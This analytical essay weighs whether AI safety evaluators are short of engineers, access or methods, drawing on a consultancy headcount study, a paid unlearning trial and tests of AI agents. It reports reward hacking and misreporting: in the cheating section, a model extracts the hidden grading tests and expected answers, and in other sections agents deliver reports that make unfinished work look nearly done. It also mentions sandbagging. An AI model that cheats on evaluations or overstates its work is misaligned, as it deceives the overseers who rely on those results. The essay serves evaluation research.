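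Publishing tests also helps people who want to cheat on them. Taylor replies that the government publishes its encryption algorithms and they remain secure. But tests differ from encryption algorithms because a model can be trained on them once they are published. CAISI could publish the software and the scoring method but keep the individual tasks secret. Experts would then have to keep writing new tasks, perhaps with help from AI agents.

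### Evaluators with money and access who still lack staff

People who consider talent the main shortage can reply that methods come from the same few researchers. Inventing a better test for sandbagging takes more research experience than running an existing one. Cotra's proposal would therefore increase demand for the senior people who are hardest to hire. Chiodo emphasizes access, but he also told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

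METR's experience supports this reply. Some years ago, a METR staff member wrote in an online discussion that the labs' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. METR has since published a growing series of reviews based on confidential access, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million. Yet 金融界 reports that it remains short of staff, while governments, companies and even religious groups ask it for help.

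This suggests that people become the scarce resource once labs grant access. But METR gets better access than almost any other evaluator, and a new organisation might hire ten good engineers and then wait months for a lab to give them access. METR's staff shortage is also mainly of experienced researchers, who would devise new methods, so it is partly a shortage of methods.

An experiment could test whether people, access or methods are the scarcest by varying team size and access independently. Researchers could plant known faults in several models, such as a habit of deliberately failing certain tests, and assign the models to teams of four or twelve engineers. Some teams of each size would have only ordinary query access, and others would have full internal access. If larger teams found more faults with the same access, that would support hiring more engineers. If team size made little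 difference but deeper access helped, evaluators should bargain for access before they recruit. If even the large teams with full access missed the faults, the field would need better methods first.

An easier approach would be for evaluators to record whether they left each question unanswered because they had too few staff, no permission or no known method. METR's growth could also provide evidence. If it doubled its staff and kept the same access, but the findings of its next study of a lab were just as uncertain, hiring alone would look like a poor remedy.

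## How many qualified people there are

Nobody keeps a register of engineers who could evaluate a frontier model. In the most detailed count so far, which covers only consulting firms, Schons and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 1,100, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. That range is enough people to staff between about seven and ninety organisations the size of METR. Qualified people in other companies and universities almost certainly outnumber those in consultancies, although the evidence about them is much rougher.

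### Finding the firms and rating their staff

The researchers listed 2,121 organisations from their own contacts, web searches, business databases, research papers and the records of three large machine learning conferences. They kept the 403 that credibly offered machine learning consulting. According to MxS, these had about 3.27 million employees on LinkedIn.

The researchers searched only in English. In one business database, they also excluded companies whose descriptions mentioned terms such as "cyber security" and "cloud". This removed many irrelevant results but probably also removed some computer security firms that could take part in audits.

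To count as "ML research talent", a person had to be able to train a model such as GPT-2 from scratch, turn a written method into working code, and work out why a training run had gone wrong. They also had to be able to read research papers and explain their own progress clearly. The definition excludes people who only fine-tune existing models, run machine learning systems or program graphics chips. It is stricter than some evaluation work requires, since an engineer who has only fine-tuned models could still build simulated networks and do some of the elicitation.

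The researchers rated 585 people's CVs by hand and judged 153 of them qualified. The CVs came from frontier labs, small safety organisations and large IT consultancies. The researchers then built six automatic raters, three using keywords and three using language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4).

The keyword filters looked for terms such as "interpretability" and "research scientist", and some rejected profiles containing words such as "customer", "management" or "certificate". Consultants have good reason to mention customers and certificates on LinkedIn, so these filters may have missed some who qualified. One filter found 30% of the qualified people among the 585 and wrongly accepted 2% of the unqualified. Claude found 59% and wrongly accepted 2.5%, while Gemini found 71% but wrongly accepted 17%.

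### Turning six ratings into a headcount

A simple majority vote among the six raters would be misleading, because they tend to make the same mistakes. For instance, the three language models might all overrate someone who has used a famous model but never trained one, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence than three independent opinions. The researchers used the 585 CVs to measure how often each rater was wrong and how often each pair was wrong together, and built a statistical model that accounted for both.

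The model also needs a prior, a starting assumption about how common qualified people are. The researchers assumed an average of 10% in firms with fewer than 100 employees, 5% in firms with 100 to 1,000, 1% in firms with 1,000 to 10,000, and 0.1% in larger ones. Assuming a lower share in larger firms is sensible in principle, since a specialist firm of 50 people probably has a higher proportion of qualified people than a conglomerate.

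Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the ratings. For each employee, the probability of being qualified is:

*share × chance of these ratings if qualified ÷ (share × chance of these ratings if qualified + (1 − share) × chance of these ratings if not qualified)*

"Share" is the assumed proportion of qualified people in a firm of that size. A firm's expected number of qualified people is the sum of each person's probability of being qualified.

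Finally, the researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times. Each time, they resampled the hand-rated CVs, drew a new assumed share from a range around the average, and used the calculated probabilities to decide at random which employees qualified. The median result was 1,121 qualified employees. A tenth of the results fell below 252 and a tenth above 3,165.

On the hand-rated CVs, the combined method found 79.1% of qualified people (its sensitivity) and rejected 92.6% of the others (its specificity). Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers had already used these CVs to choose the keywords and to compare 22 combinations of prompts, models and settings.

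### Where the 1,121 people work

The 20 largest firms each have more than 10,000 employees and together have about 96% of all employees at the 403 firms. An estimated 401 of their employees are qualified, or about one in 7,900. At the other 383 firms, the proportion is about one in 160. MxS reports that 81 firms have roughly 80% of the qualified people, so a buyer could ignore most of the firms.

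Thirty-one firms have estimates of ten or more, which add up to 825 people. Sorted by headquarters, they are:

| Headquarters | Firms | Estimated qualified people | Largest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 278 | Scale AI (45), IBM (42) |
| EU and UK | 9 | 263 | Accenture (76), Deloitte (54) |
| India | 2 | 97 | Tata Consultancy Services (87) |
| South Korea and Japan | 4 | 69 | Preferred Networks (22), Naver Cloud (20) |
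| Russia | 1 | 60 | Yandex (60) |
| Canada | 1 | 45 | Cohere (45) |
| Israel | 1 | 13 | Data Science Group (13) |

A firm's headquarters is a poor guide to where its staff work. Accenture, for example, counts as Irish but has staff all over the world. An evaluator that needs people in San Francisco, or people with US security clearances, would have to ask each firm how many it has.

Some of these companies are also not consultancies in the usual sense. Yandex, Cohere, Mistral, Preferred Networks, Naver Cloud, Liquid AI and Upstage develop their own language models and together have 203 of the qualified people. Cerebras and SambaNova, which make AI chips, have another 49. These companies do some consulting, but a frontier lab would have good reason not to show an unreleased model to a competitor, and a US lab is especially unlikely to show one to Yandex. Without these nine companies, the estimate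 falls to about 870.

### Why large firms are so hard to count

Even an accurate test produces mostly false positives when the trait it tests for is rare. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees and 1,000 of them qualify. With the measured error rates, the combined method would correctly pick 791 of them and wrongly pick 666 of the other 9,000, so about 54% of its picks would be right. If only ten employees qualify, the method would correctly pick eight and wrongly pick 739, so about 1% of its picks would be right.

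| Employees in firm | Assumed share qualified | Correct picks per 10,000 staff | Wrong picks per 10,000 staff | Picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 10% | 791 | 666 | 54% |
| 100–1,000 | 5% | 396 | 703 | 36% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 1% | 79 | 733 | 10% |
| More than 10,000 | 0.1% | 8 | 739 | 1% |

Schons and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to correct for this problem, but the correction depends on the share of people they assumed to be qualified. When qualified people are this rare, doubling the assumed share roughly doubles the estimate. If the true average in the largest firms were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the estimate of 401 would rise to about 800 and the total to about 1,500.

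The interval for the largest firms, 57 to 1,474, also mostly reflects the prior, because the ratings reduced the estimate but hardly reduced the uncertainty. The researchers drew the assumed share for these firms from a range with a median of 0.07%. A tenth of the values in that range are below 0.01% and a tenth are above 0.23%, which are about 0.15 and 3.3 times the median. The limits of the final interval are similarly spread, at 0.14 and 3.7 times the estimate of 401.

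The ratings for these firms were also less informative. The language models read about 250,000 profiles, and reading millions more would have been expensive. For most of the largest firms, the researchers had only the number of employees who matched each keyword filter, not which people matched several. They therefore generated synthetic employee records that matched those totals, assuming that the filters overlapped as they did in the hand-rated CVs. At firms with both kinds of data, the synthetic records gave estimates about twice as high as the real ones, so the researchers halved the synthetic results. Five firms estimated this way (Tata, Accenture, Deloitte, IBM and Capgemini) account for almost 300 of the 401.

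The prior can make an estimate positive where no rater found a qualified person. The six raters found no matches among the 47,000 employees of a Brazilian company listed as Supply Solutions. The company's estimate was still three people, with an interval of zero to ten. That is a reasonable allowance for people the raters missed, but it doesn't help a buyer find engineers.

### Testing the method on known companies

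The researchers also tried the method on AI companies and on companies with little to do with AI. The ranking was sensible, with high counts for established AI companies and low or zero counts for Patagonia, Crocs and the British Museum (MxS), but the AI companies' counts look far too low.

| Organisation | Staff on LinkedIn | Staff picked by Claude | Estimated qualified people (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
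| Google DeepMind | 6,500 | 1,285 | 237 (166–414) |
| OpenAI | 6,500 | 397 | 96 (61–173) |
| Hugging Face | 603 | 67 | 46 (27–80) |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | Not used | 9 (1–26) |
| Mila, a Canadian AI research institute | 872 | Not used | 0 (0–0) |
| Burberry | 8,500 | 1 | 1 (0–3) |

The figure of 96 people at OpenAI who could train a model like GPT-2 seems implausibly low, since OpenAI created GPT-2. The figure for Anthropic is even less plausible, because Barnes could name about 30 experienced safety researchers there from memory.

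One cause is the researchers' prior assumption that about 1% of people in a company of OpenAI's size would qualify, which may be right for a consultancy but is wrong for a frontier lab. Claude's count can be corrected for its measured errors without a prior, by subtracting the expected false positives and allowing for the people it missed. This gives about 410 qualified people at OpenAI and 2,000 at Google DeepMind, roughly four and eight times the published estimates. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the method undercounts qualified people at companies with unusually high concentrations of talent, including the consultancies a buyer would most like to find.

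Two further problems with Anthropic's figure are that the researchers had only keyword counts for it and that they halved the result. People at labs may also write short LinkedIn profiles because, unlike many consultants, they don't need to advertise themselves. The undercount is therefore probably smaller at consultancies than at Anthropic.

The result for Burberry suggests another reason for undercounting. Claude wrongly accepted 2.5% of the unqualified people among the hand-rated CVs. At that rate it should have picked more than 200 people at Burberry, but it picked one. Shop managers are easy to reject, while many of the hand-rated CVs belonged to people in technical jobs who nearly qualified. The false-positive rate in an ordinary workforce is therefore probably much lower than the measured 2.5%. If so, the 1% in the table of error rates is a worst case, and the statistical model gave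 too little weight to genuine matches in large firms.

Errors in the LinkedIn data push the count both up and down. The German consultancy Alexander Thamm is listed with one employee and has an estimate of zero, although Gemini picked 17 people there. PwC is listed with 5,100 employees, a small fraction of its real workforce, and also has an estimate of zero. But a Belgian firm called Physics is listed with 47,000 employees, probably because the search matched other organisations with that word in their names. Faculty is listed with 939 employees, more than twice the staff it reported when Accenture bought it.

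For the firms in the work trial, the estimates agreed with what the firms said about their own capacity and with the researchers' reading of their CVs, which makes the figures for small and medium-sized consultancies more believable. The 403 firms probably employ more than 1,121 people who meet the definition. The number at genuine consultancies could still be below 1,121, since about a fifth of the people counted work for companies that make models or chips.

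### The comparison with MATS

Schons and colleagues point out that their estimate is about twice the number of MATS alumni. MATS has supported more than 500 researchers. But at the lower end of the interval, the consultancies would have only half as many qualified people as MATS has alumni.

MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, which would be about 375 people out of 500. A third of the 1,121 consultants would have to move into the field to add the same number. But MATS also trains people in policy and strategy, and many of those alumni would not meet the engineering definition. The comparison mainly shows how small the field is, since a few hundred extra engineers would be a large increase.

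### Qualified people outside consultancies

Most qualified people outside the frontier labs probably don't work for consultancies. In Schons and colleagues' test cases, their method found 46 qualified people at Hugging Face, 24 at the non-profit research institute AI2 and 13 at the search start-up Perplexity. Those 83 people outnumber the 76 it found among Accenture's 550,000 employees.

Larger surveys of the workforce use looser definitions. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. The estimate includes people who design, train, fine-tune or deploy models, people who write the software around them, and some managers. Their research centre's previous definition, which counted whole occupations, would have given nearly 28 million.

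The two researchers trained a program to recognise job adverts for AI development. They estimated how many people in each occupation do this work by multiplying the share of adverts the program picked by the number of people employed. This assumes that existing jobs resemble advertised ones, which may not hold when hiring changes quickly. About half of the 108 adverts they tested the program on were for AI development, compared with fewer than 1% of all American job adverts, so its accuracy on the test doesn't show how many of its picks were right in the full data. The same problem makes large consultancies hard to count.

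No survey shows how many of the 519,000 could train a model from scratch. If 1% could, that would be about 5,200 people; 5% would be about 26,000. These percentages are guesses, but they don't seem high for people who build AI. Using a method that seems to undercount AI companies, Schons and colleagues found that nearly 8% of Hugging Face's entire staff qualified. Some of the 519,000 work at frontier labs, and excluding them would matter much more if the true number were near 5,200. Even then, the United States alone would probably have more qualified people outside the labs than the 403 consultancies have worldwide.

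*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, covers 1.6 million AI professionals in 84 countries. It separates people who research, develop or apply deep learning from other software and data workers. Germany has more than 17,000 people in the deep-learning group, about 15% of its AI workforce. The same share of all 1.6 million would be about 230,000 people. Many of them adapt existing models and would fail the stricter test, but if only 1% passed, that would still be 2,300 people. Interface's totals are approximate too, because it classified the profiles with a language model that was right about 80% of the time on a test of 100.

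An English-language search is likely to miss some of the countries with the most specialised workforces. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) estimates, from samples of 1,000 profiles per country, that deep-learning specialists made up 27% of the AI workforce in South Korea, 23% in Israel and 20% in Japan. Schons and colleagues found several strong firms in these countries, including Naver Cloud and Preferred Networks, but may have missed smaller ones that advertise only in Korean, Hebrew or Japanese.

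India accounts for more than 16% of the AI workforce that Interface measured. The median salary for a software professional there is about $12,000, compared with $131,450 in the United States. Deep-learning specialists earn more, but an evaluator could still hire engineers in Bengaluru for much less than in San Francisco, if a lab let them work on its models remotely. Interface has little data on China, so the worldwide total is higher than its figures, but US labs and the US government would probably not accept evaluators based in China.

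### Researchers leaving universities

Universities are the other large source, and companies have been hiring more of their graduates. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tracks the careers of about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 39% worked in industry three years later, compared with 53% of the 2020 graduates. The share at six large technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%, while the share in tenure-track university jobs fell from 26% to 15%.

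This makes universities a weaker source than they used to be, but the largest companies haven't hired everyone. About 47% of the 2020 graduates were still in academia, and about 42% worked for companies other than those six. American universities award about 4,000 PhDs a year in computer science and electrical engineering. If the same shares applied to them, about 1,900 of each year's graduates would be in academia and 1,700 at other companies. Only some of them train models, and the other companies include OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, each year's graduates could include several hundred people worth approaching.

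The large companies are particularly good at hiring the people that evaluators would want. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers whose first paper at a leading AI conference was accepted with similar researchers whose paper was rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of joining one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. A 2025 study cited in Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) found that highly cited researchers with about five years' experience were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than average researchers with ten years' experience.

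Evaluators therefore have a better chance with PhD students if they contact them before the companies do. Evaluators may also have an advantage over companies that keep their research secret. Schneier on Security cites evidence that researchers may accept about 20% less pay for an industry job that lets them publish than for a similar job that doesn't. METR publishes much of its work, though a researcher examining a lab's confidential systems would have to accept some restrictions on publishing.

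### Supply against demand

How many people evaluators need depends on how many developers they cover and how closely. As an illustration, suppose that each team has six engineers and works full-time on one developer. Five developers with one team each would need 30 engineers, almost as many people as METR employs. Eight developers with two teams each would need 96, and ten with three teams each would need 180. This is the share of the consultancies' qualified people that each case would require:

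| Qualified people in the 403 firms | 30 engineers needed | 96 engineers needed | 180 engineers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 252 (lower limit) | 12% | 38% | 71% |
| 870 (excluding the nine developers and chipmakers) | 3% | 11% | 21% |
| 1,121 (middle estimate) | 3% | 9% | 16% |
| 3,165 (upper limit) | 1% | 3% | 6% |

The consultancies have enough people in every case, but most of them are unlikely to be available. If one in twelve of the 1,121 people were available, the same as the proportion of companies that reached the work trial, there would be about 93. If five-eighths of those could do the work, the same as the share of trial firms that earned a recommendation, about 58 would remain. That is nearly enough to give ten developers one team each, but far too few to give eight developers two teams each.

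The assumptions about the work matter as much as the headcount. If only four of the six people on a team needed to be able to train models, demand would fall to between 20 and 120 people. If instead consultants could give only four months a year, demand would triple to between 90 and 540.

The wider pool makes the higher levels of demand easier to meet. If 5,200 people in the United States qualify and 2% are available, the pool would add 104 engineers, enough to meet the middle level of demand without consultants. There would still be a shortage if most of these people wanted to stay in their jobs, or if labs accepted only a few of them. Ten developers with three teams each would also need 30 people able to lead a team, and none of these headcounts measures how many people can.

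## Whether they can do the work

A LinkedIn profile can suggest that someone knows how to train a model, but not how well they would work for an evaluator. The best direct evidence comes from a paid three-day trial that Schons and colleagues ran in July and August 2025. Three of the eight firms scored above 90%, two between 50% and 70%, and three below 50%. So some outside engineers can do difficult technical work at short notice, but it is less clear whether they could handle the parts of an evaluation that the trial left out, or whether AI agents have since made them unnecessary.

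### The unlearning task

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge that a model picked up in training, such as details that would help someone make a biological weapon. An algorithm called RMU does this by disrupting the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted material, while leaving its activity on other text mostly unchanged. But a model can still store knowledge that seems to be gone, and a little retraining may bring it back.

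The firms had to build a version of RMU that divides the unwanted material into batches and makes the model forget them in stages. The method, from a 2025 paper by Qian and colleagues, is intended to ensure that retraining the model on one batch recovers less of the others. The firms then had to fit their program into a codebase that Deeb and colleagues released in 2024 for testing whether unlearning works. In that test, researchers retrain a model on some of the facts it should have forgotten and check whether the remaining facts come back too.

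A complete submission therefore required the engineers to understand a recent research paper, learn code that other people had written, write the new program, run it to completion on a model, and test the result. A mistake at any stage could produce a plausible but wrong number. For example, if the program damaged the whole model, the dangerous facts would seem to be gone, but the model would also lose much of what it was meant to keep.

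This task is fairly close to some real audit work. A lab might claim that it has removed hazardous knowledge from a model, and an auditor with enough access could check by retraining the model. An AAL-2 audit includes rerunning a lab's own experiments, which also means getting somebody else's research code to work. The task is less like the cyberattack evaluation described earlier, where the engineer needs to know about computer networks as well as models.

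### How the firms scored

The two markers scored each submission from 0 to 3 on several criteria, and Schons and colleagues averaged the weighted results. Technical correctness counted for 40%, experimental rigour for 25%, and code quality and communication for 15% each. Innovation and other extras could add as much as 10%.

| Result | Score | Consulting firms | Runs by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
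| Recommended | Above 70% | 3 (all above 90%) | 0 |
| Conditionally recommended | 50–70% | 2 | 0 |
| Not recommended | Below 50% | 3 | 16 (all 30–40%) |

With these weights, a team could not pass on presentation alone, because full marks for code quality and communication would earn only 30 points. A firm that scored above 90% without any bonus must have earned at least 35 of the 40 points for correctness and 20 of the 25 for rigour. Schons and colleagues call the trial "proof of existence" for engineers who can do such work to the highest standard, and the three best scores justify that description.

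All eight firms had passed a scored application and an interview, yet as many failed as excelled. A buyer who relied on those two steps would have been about as likely to hire a team that couldn't finish the job properly as an excellent one.

Schons and colleagues approached 97 firms. Twenty applied, and only three of those, about one in seven, proved excellent. Most of the companies that dropped out never attempted the task, so their absence is evidence of how hard they are to recruit but little evidence about their skill.

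The firms charged between $45 and $350 an hour, and two worked for free. A paid trial with two people working eight hours a day would have cost about $2,200 to $16,800. Schons and colleagues kept each firm's name and results confidential, so nobody outside the study can tell whether the expensive firms did better.

The two free trials may have been a way to win the two-month project offered afterwards, but they may also reflect real interest in the work. Schons writes on MxS that there was "genuine excitement on the consultancy side for challenging research work". This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that consultants would lack commitment, although three days on an unusual problem are more exciting than a month of repeating the same test.

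### Limits of the trial

The firms chose to apply, and each presumably sent some of its best people, so the roughly 1,100 people in the headcount could score much lower on average. This may not matter to a buyer if the same engineers stay for the whole contract, but a firm that wins a project with its two best people could later move them to a larger client.

Eight firms is also a small sample. If they had been chosen at random, a pass rate of five in eight would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 91% (95% confidence interval). In the previous section's illustration, 58 of the 93 available consultants could do the work. That number would be 23 at the lower limit and 85 at the upper one. The firms weren't chosen at random, so the real uncertainty is larger, and some of the eight may not have been among the 403 in the headcount.

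No researchers from labs or universities did the task for comparison. The three best firms would be roughly equal to METR's engineers if those engineers would have scored 95%, but would look exceptional if the engineers would have scored only 70%, perhaps because three days was too short. Schons and colleagues compared the firms with AI agents instead, which shows that the better firms beat the agents of 2025 but not how they compare with experienced evaluators.

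Performance on a single task is also weak evidence of skill in other specialisms. An engineer who can make a model forget facts may never have studied how a model represents deception internally, or built a realistic computer network. A firm might do well at one and badly at another, so a buyer would need a separate trial for each.

A more serious limitation is that the firms received the question, the method, the codebase and the measure of success. In a real evaluation, somebody has to decide these. The better consultancies wanted an outside research lead to make such decisions, so even they may not have considered this their strength.

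The firms also had little ambiguous evidence to interpret, unlike METR in its October study of Anthropic. The trial tested this skill a little, since the markers gave points for rigour and insight, and a careful team would have noticed if its program had ruined the model. But a team could score above 90% without having to tell a client that the evidence was inconclusive.

### Auditing every role in the development team

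Two engineers could not meet the standard Chiodo described to Krywko, that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. A frontier lab has people who filter training data, keep thousands of chips running together, train models through rewards, build safety filters and decide when a product is ready. Two engineers who can implement an unlearning method might cover one or two of these roles.

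Chiodo rightly points out that, in audits of how a company works, people in each role know of mistakes that others would miss. Someone who has filtered training data, for instance, might think to check whether it contains a translated copy of a secret test. An auditor without that experience could read the lab's filtering policy, find it sensible and not think to check for translations.

The rule seems too strict for testing the finished system. A tester can show that a safeguard fails without having built one. In three weeks, one METR employee found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. Matching every role makes more sense for a years-long AAL-3 audit than for an AAL-1 audit. The lead auditor could also bring in some specialists for a week at a time.

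If evaluators followed Chiodo's rule, they would need a wider range of outsiders. Schons and colleagues excluded people who only run machine learning systems or program graphics chips, but an audit team would need both. An engineer who manages a bank's data could be well suited to examining a lab's data, even if they have never trained a language model. Some roles would remain hard to match, because few organisations outside the frontier labs train models on tens of thousands of chips. For those roles, an evaluator might have to hire a former lab employee or say in its report that it did not examine that work.

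### Other signs of how outsiders perform

There is little other public evidence on how well newcomers do this work. Training programmes report participants' confidence and later jobs, but these don't show whether the participants' evaluations were sound. METR's reports suggest that its recruits from other fields learned to do this work well, but those recruits work in teams, so the reports can't show how an engineer hired straight from a software company would manage alone.

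Volunteers' contributions to open collections of evaluations might be more useful evidence, because anyone can inspect the code. When a maintainer accepts a contribution, that is some evidence that it runs and follows the project's rules, but weaker evidence that the test measures what its name suggests. A better record of outsiders' performance would include how often other evaluators reused each contribution and how often someone later found a serious flaw in it.

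### AI agents and the same task

Schons and colleagues also had a member of METR's technical staff give the task to AI agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model made eight attempts, and the staff member tried repeatedly to get better work out of the agents. None of the 16 attempts passed.

The agents failed, although most of them wrote a reasonably well-documented program, fitted it into the codebase and produced a coherent report. Only a few ran any unlearning to completion, and none carried out the retraining test. A client who read the report but not the logs might have thought the work was nearly finished, when it lacked the result the client had asked for.

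That was in the summer of 2025, and models are now far stronger. Newsroom America reports that in METR's original measurements, the length of software tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months. If that pace held from August 2025 to December 2026, the length has doubled four times, to about 16 times what it was. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks, and progress remained exponential on those whose results a computer can check.

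Models have also improved at the kind of engineering that Schons and colleagues used to define talent in their headcount. METR (2026), summarizing its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on the model's strong performance in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic. The ability to train a model of about this kind from scratch was the first item in Schons and colleagues' definition of a qualified person.

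A current agent would therefore have a good chance of passing the 2025 trial. The study's code is public, so anyone with access to a strong model could test this, probably for less than the cheapest of the paid firms charged. A pass would be somewhat less impressive now than in 2025, because newer models' training data may include the paper that describes the method.

### Judging what to test

Agents are much weaker at deciding what to test. In METR's November update, none of the AI-designed evaluations proved useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which also depends on judgement.

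Newsroom America reports that METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" in evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being useful. Either way, models have improved quickly, and people's advantage in this task may be temporary.

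Progress here may be slower than in coding. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, and thousands of times a day, a computer can reward a program for passing its tests. It can't easily reward a good choice of research question, because people may disagree about the choice and might need months to see whether it led to useful results. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Evaluators planning next year's hiring will therefore have no dependable forecast of when AI could take over these decisions.

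An earlier METR test found the same weakness in research work. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions. In a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to use and which information to prioritise. An engineer who made those mistakes in the cyberattack evaluation might carefully measure how fast the model breaks in when the client needed to know whether it could break in undetected.

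METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities with its existing tasks, and said it would need to develop more hard ones. Better AI creates work for evaluators partly because somebody has to build harder tests each time models master a set. Agents can help write these tests, but a test that is too hard for the best models is also hard for them to build and check.

### AI on an evaluator's ordinary work

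*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of six leading models at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch gave the models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work included in that score.

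One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes is especially relevant to evaluation. It had to run a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

Someone who has run many such experiments would probably suspect the limit first. The error would matter in a safety evaluation because a model that ran out of space would look less dangerous than it is. It's also easy to miss in a finished report, where 22% looks like any other result. To catch it, somebody would have to open the logs, see that the answers were cut off, and know that this usually means a set-up problem.

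Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. An evaluator who picks an AI assistant by its benchmark scores could therefore make a poor choice.

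In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference is a problem when one AI checks another's evaluation, since the checker may approve a weak design because it would have produced a similar one.

Two Claude models matched a contractor's work on one task, analysing a data centre, but fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. This suggests that Epoch expects less from contractors on that task. The evidence is limited, but it fits the view that outside workers are easiest to replace when the client has already defined the job.

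Epoch's work differs from safety evaluation, since graphic design has little to do with finding dangerous abilities. An organisation that knows its own style may also mark unfamiliar work harshly. Progress is also fast. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the October exercise because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The best average score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, if the two months' scores are comparable.

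### Cheating

Agents that work unsupervised may also take shortcuts. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

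METR said that its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 20. It scores 60% if the evaluators count cheating as failure and 80% if they count it as success. If they discard the 20 cheating attempts, it scores 60 out of 80, or 75%. Any of these figures could be defensible, depending on whether the evaluators want to know how well the model programs or how likely it is to reach a goal by any means, a choice that can't be automated.

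Agents may also cheat when they work for evaluators. An agent asked to build a test and show that it works could write one that is easy to pass, or report a run it never finished. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a careful engineer could reduce the problem. Someone would still have to check for any remaining cheating, which takes time the agent was supposed to save.

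### How much time AI saves engineers

Most evaluators will presumably give their engineers AI tools rather than choose between engineers and AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an early estimate of how much faster people work with better tools. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

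This was a pilot with one task, and the task suits AI well because a program's speed is easy to measure. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It still allows an estimate of how a better model might affect staffing.

If a share *s* of an evaluation's labour speeds up by 1.8 times and the rest takes as long as before, the time needed falls to:

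*(1 − s) + s ÷ 1.8*

The job takes 78% as long if half of the work speeds up, and 64% as long if four-fifths does. The middle case in the previous section, eight developers with two teams each, would then need about 75 or 62 engineers instead of 96. This would help, but it would not end a shortage of people. If half of the work stayed the same, even an infinitely fast coding agent would only halve the time.

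The saving could also be smaller. Engineers have to check what an agent produces, and Hong and colleagues point out that work that meets only part of the standard still needs a person to find and fix each mistake. Evaluators may also use the time they save to run more tests, which would improve their findings without reducing the number of people they need.

### What remains for people

On this evidence, an evaluation team at the end of 2026 might divide its work roughly as follows.

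| Part of the job | What AI agents can do | What people still need to do | Did the 2025 trial test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Suggest threats and possible tests | Decide which threat matters and what result would be alarming | No |
| Building tasks and scaffolds | Write most of the code | Check that each task measures the right ability | Partly; the firms wrote code to a plan |
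| Elicitation | Try many prompts and settings; fine-tune the model | Notice when a low score comes from a bad set-up | Partly |
| Running the tests | Almost all of it | Look for crashes, unfinished runs and cheating | Yes |
| Reading transcripts | Make a first pass and flag odd cases | Check a sample and decide the doubtful cases | No |
| Records and interviews | Search documents and find contradictions | Question staff and judge whether their answers are believable | No |
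| Writing the conclusion | Draft the report | Weigh conflicting evidence and take responsibility for the finding | Only slightly |

Outside engineers have proved themselves mainly in coding and running experiments, where AI agents are now strongest. This weakens the case for hiring many consultants to write code from a detailed plan. A senior evaluator with good agents could do much of that work alone, without having to negotiate a contract or get the lab to admit more people.

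The engineers are still needed. Noticing that a limit on text ruined 22% of the runs requires knowing how such experiments go wrong, which people usually learn by running them. Someone who has spent years finding out why training runs fail at a bank or a consultancy already has much of this knowledge. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that even Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, which involves many of the same tasks.

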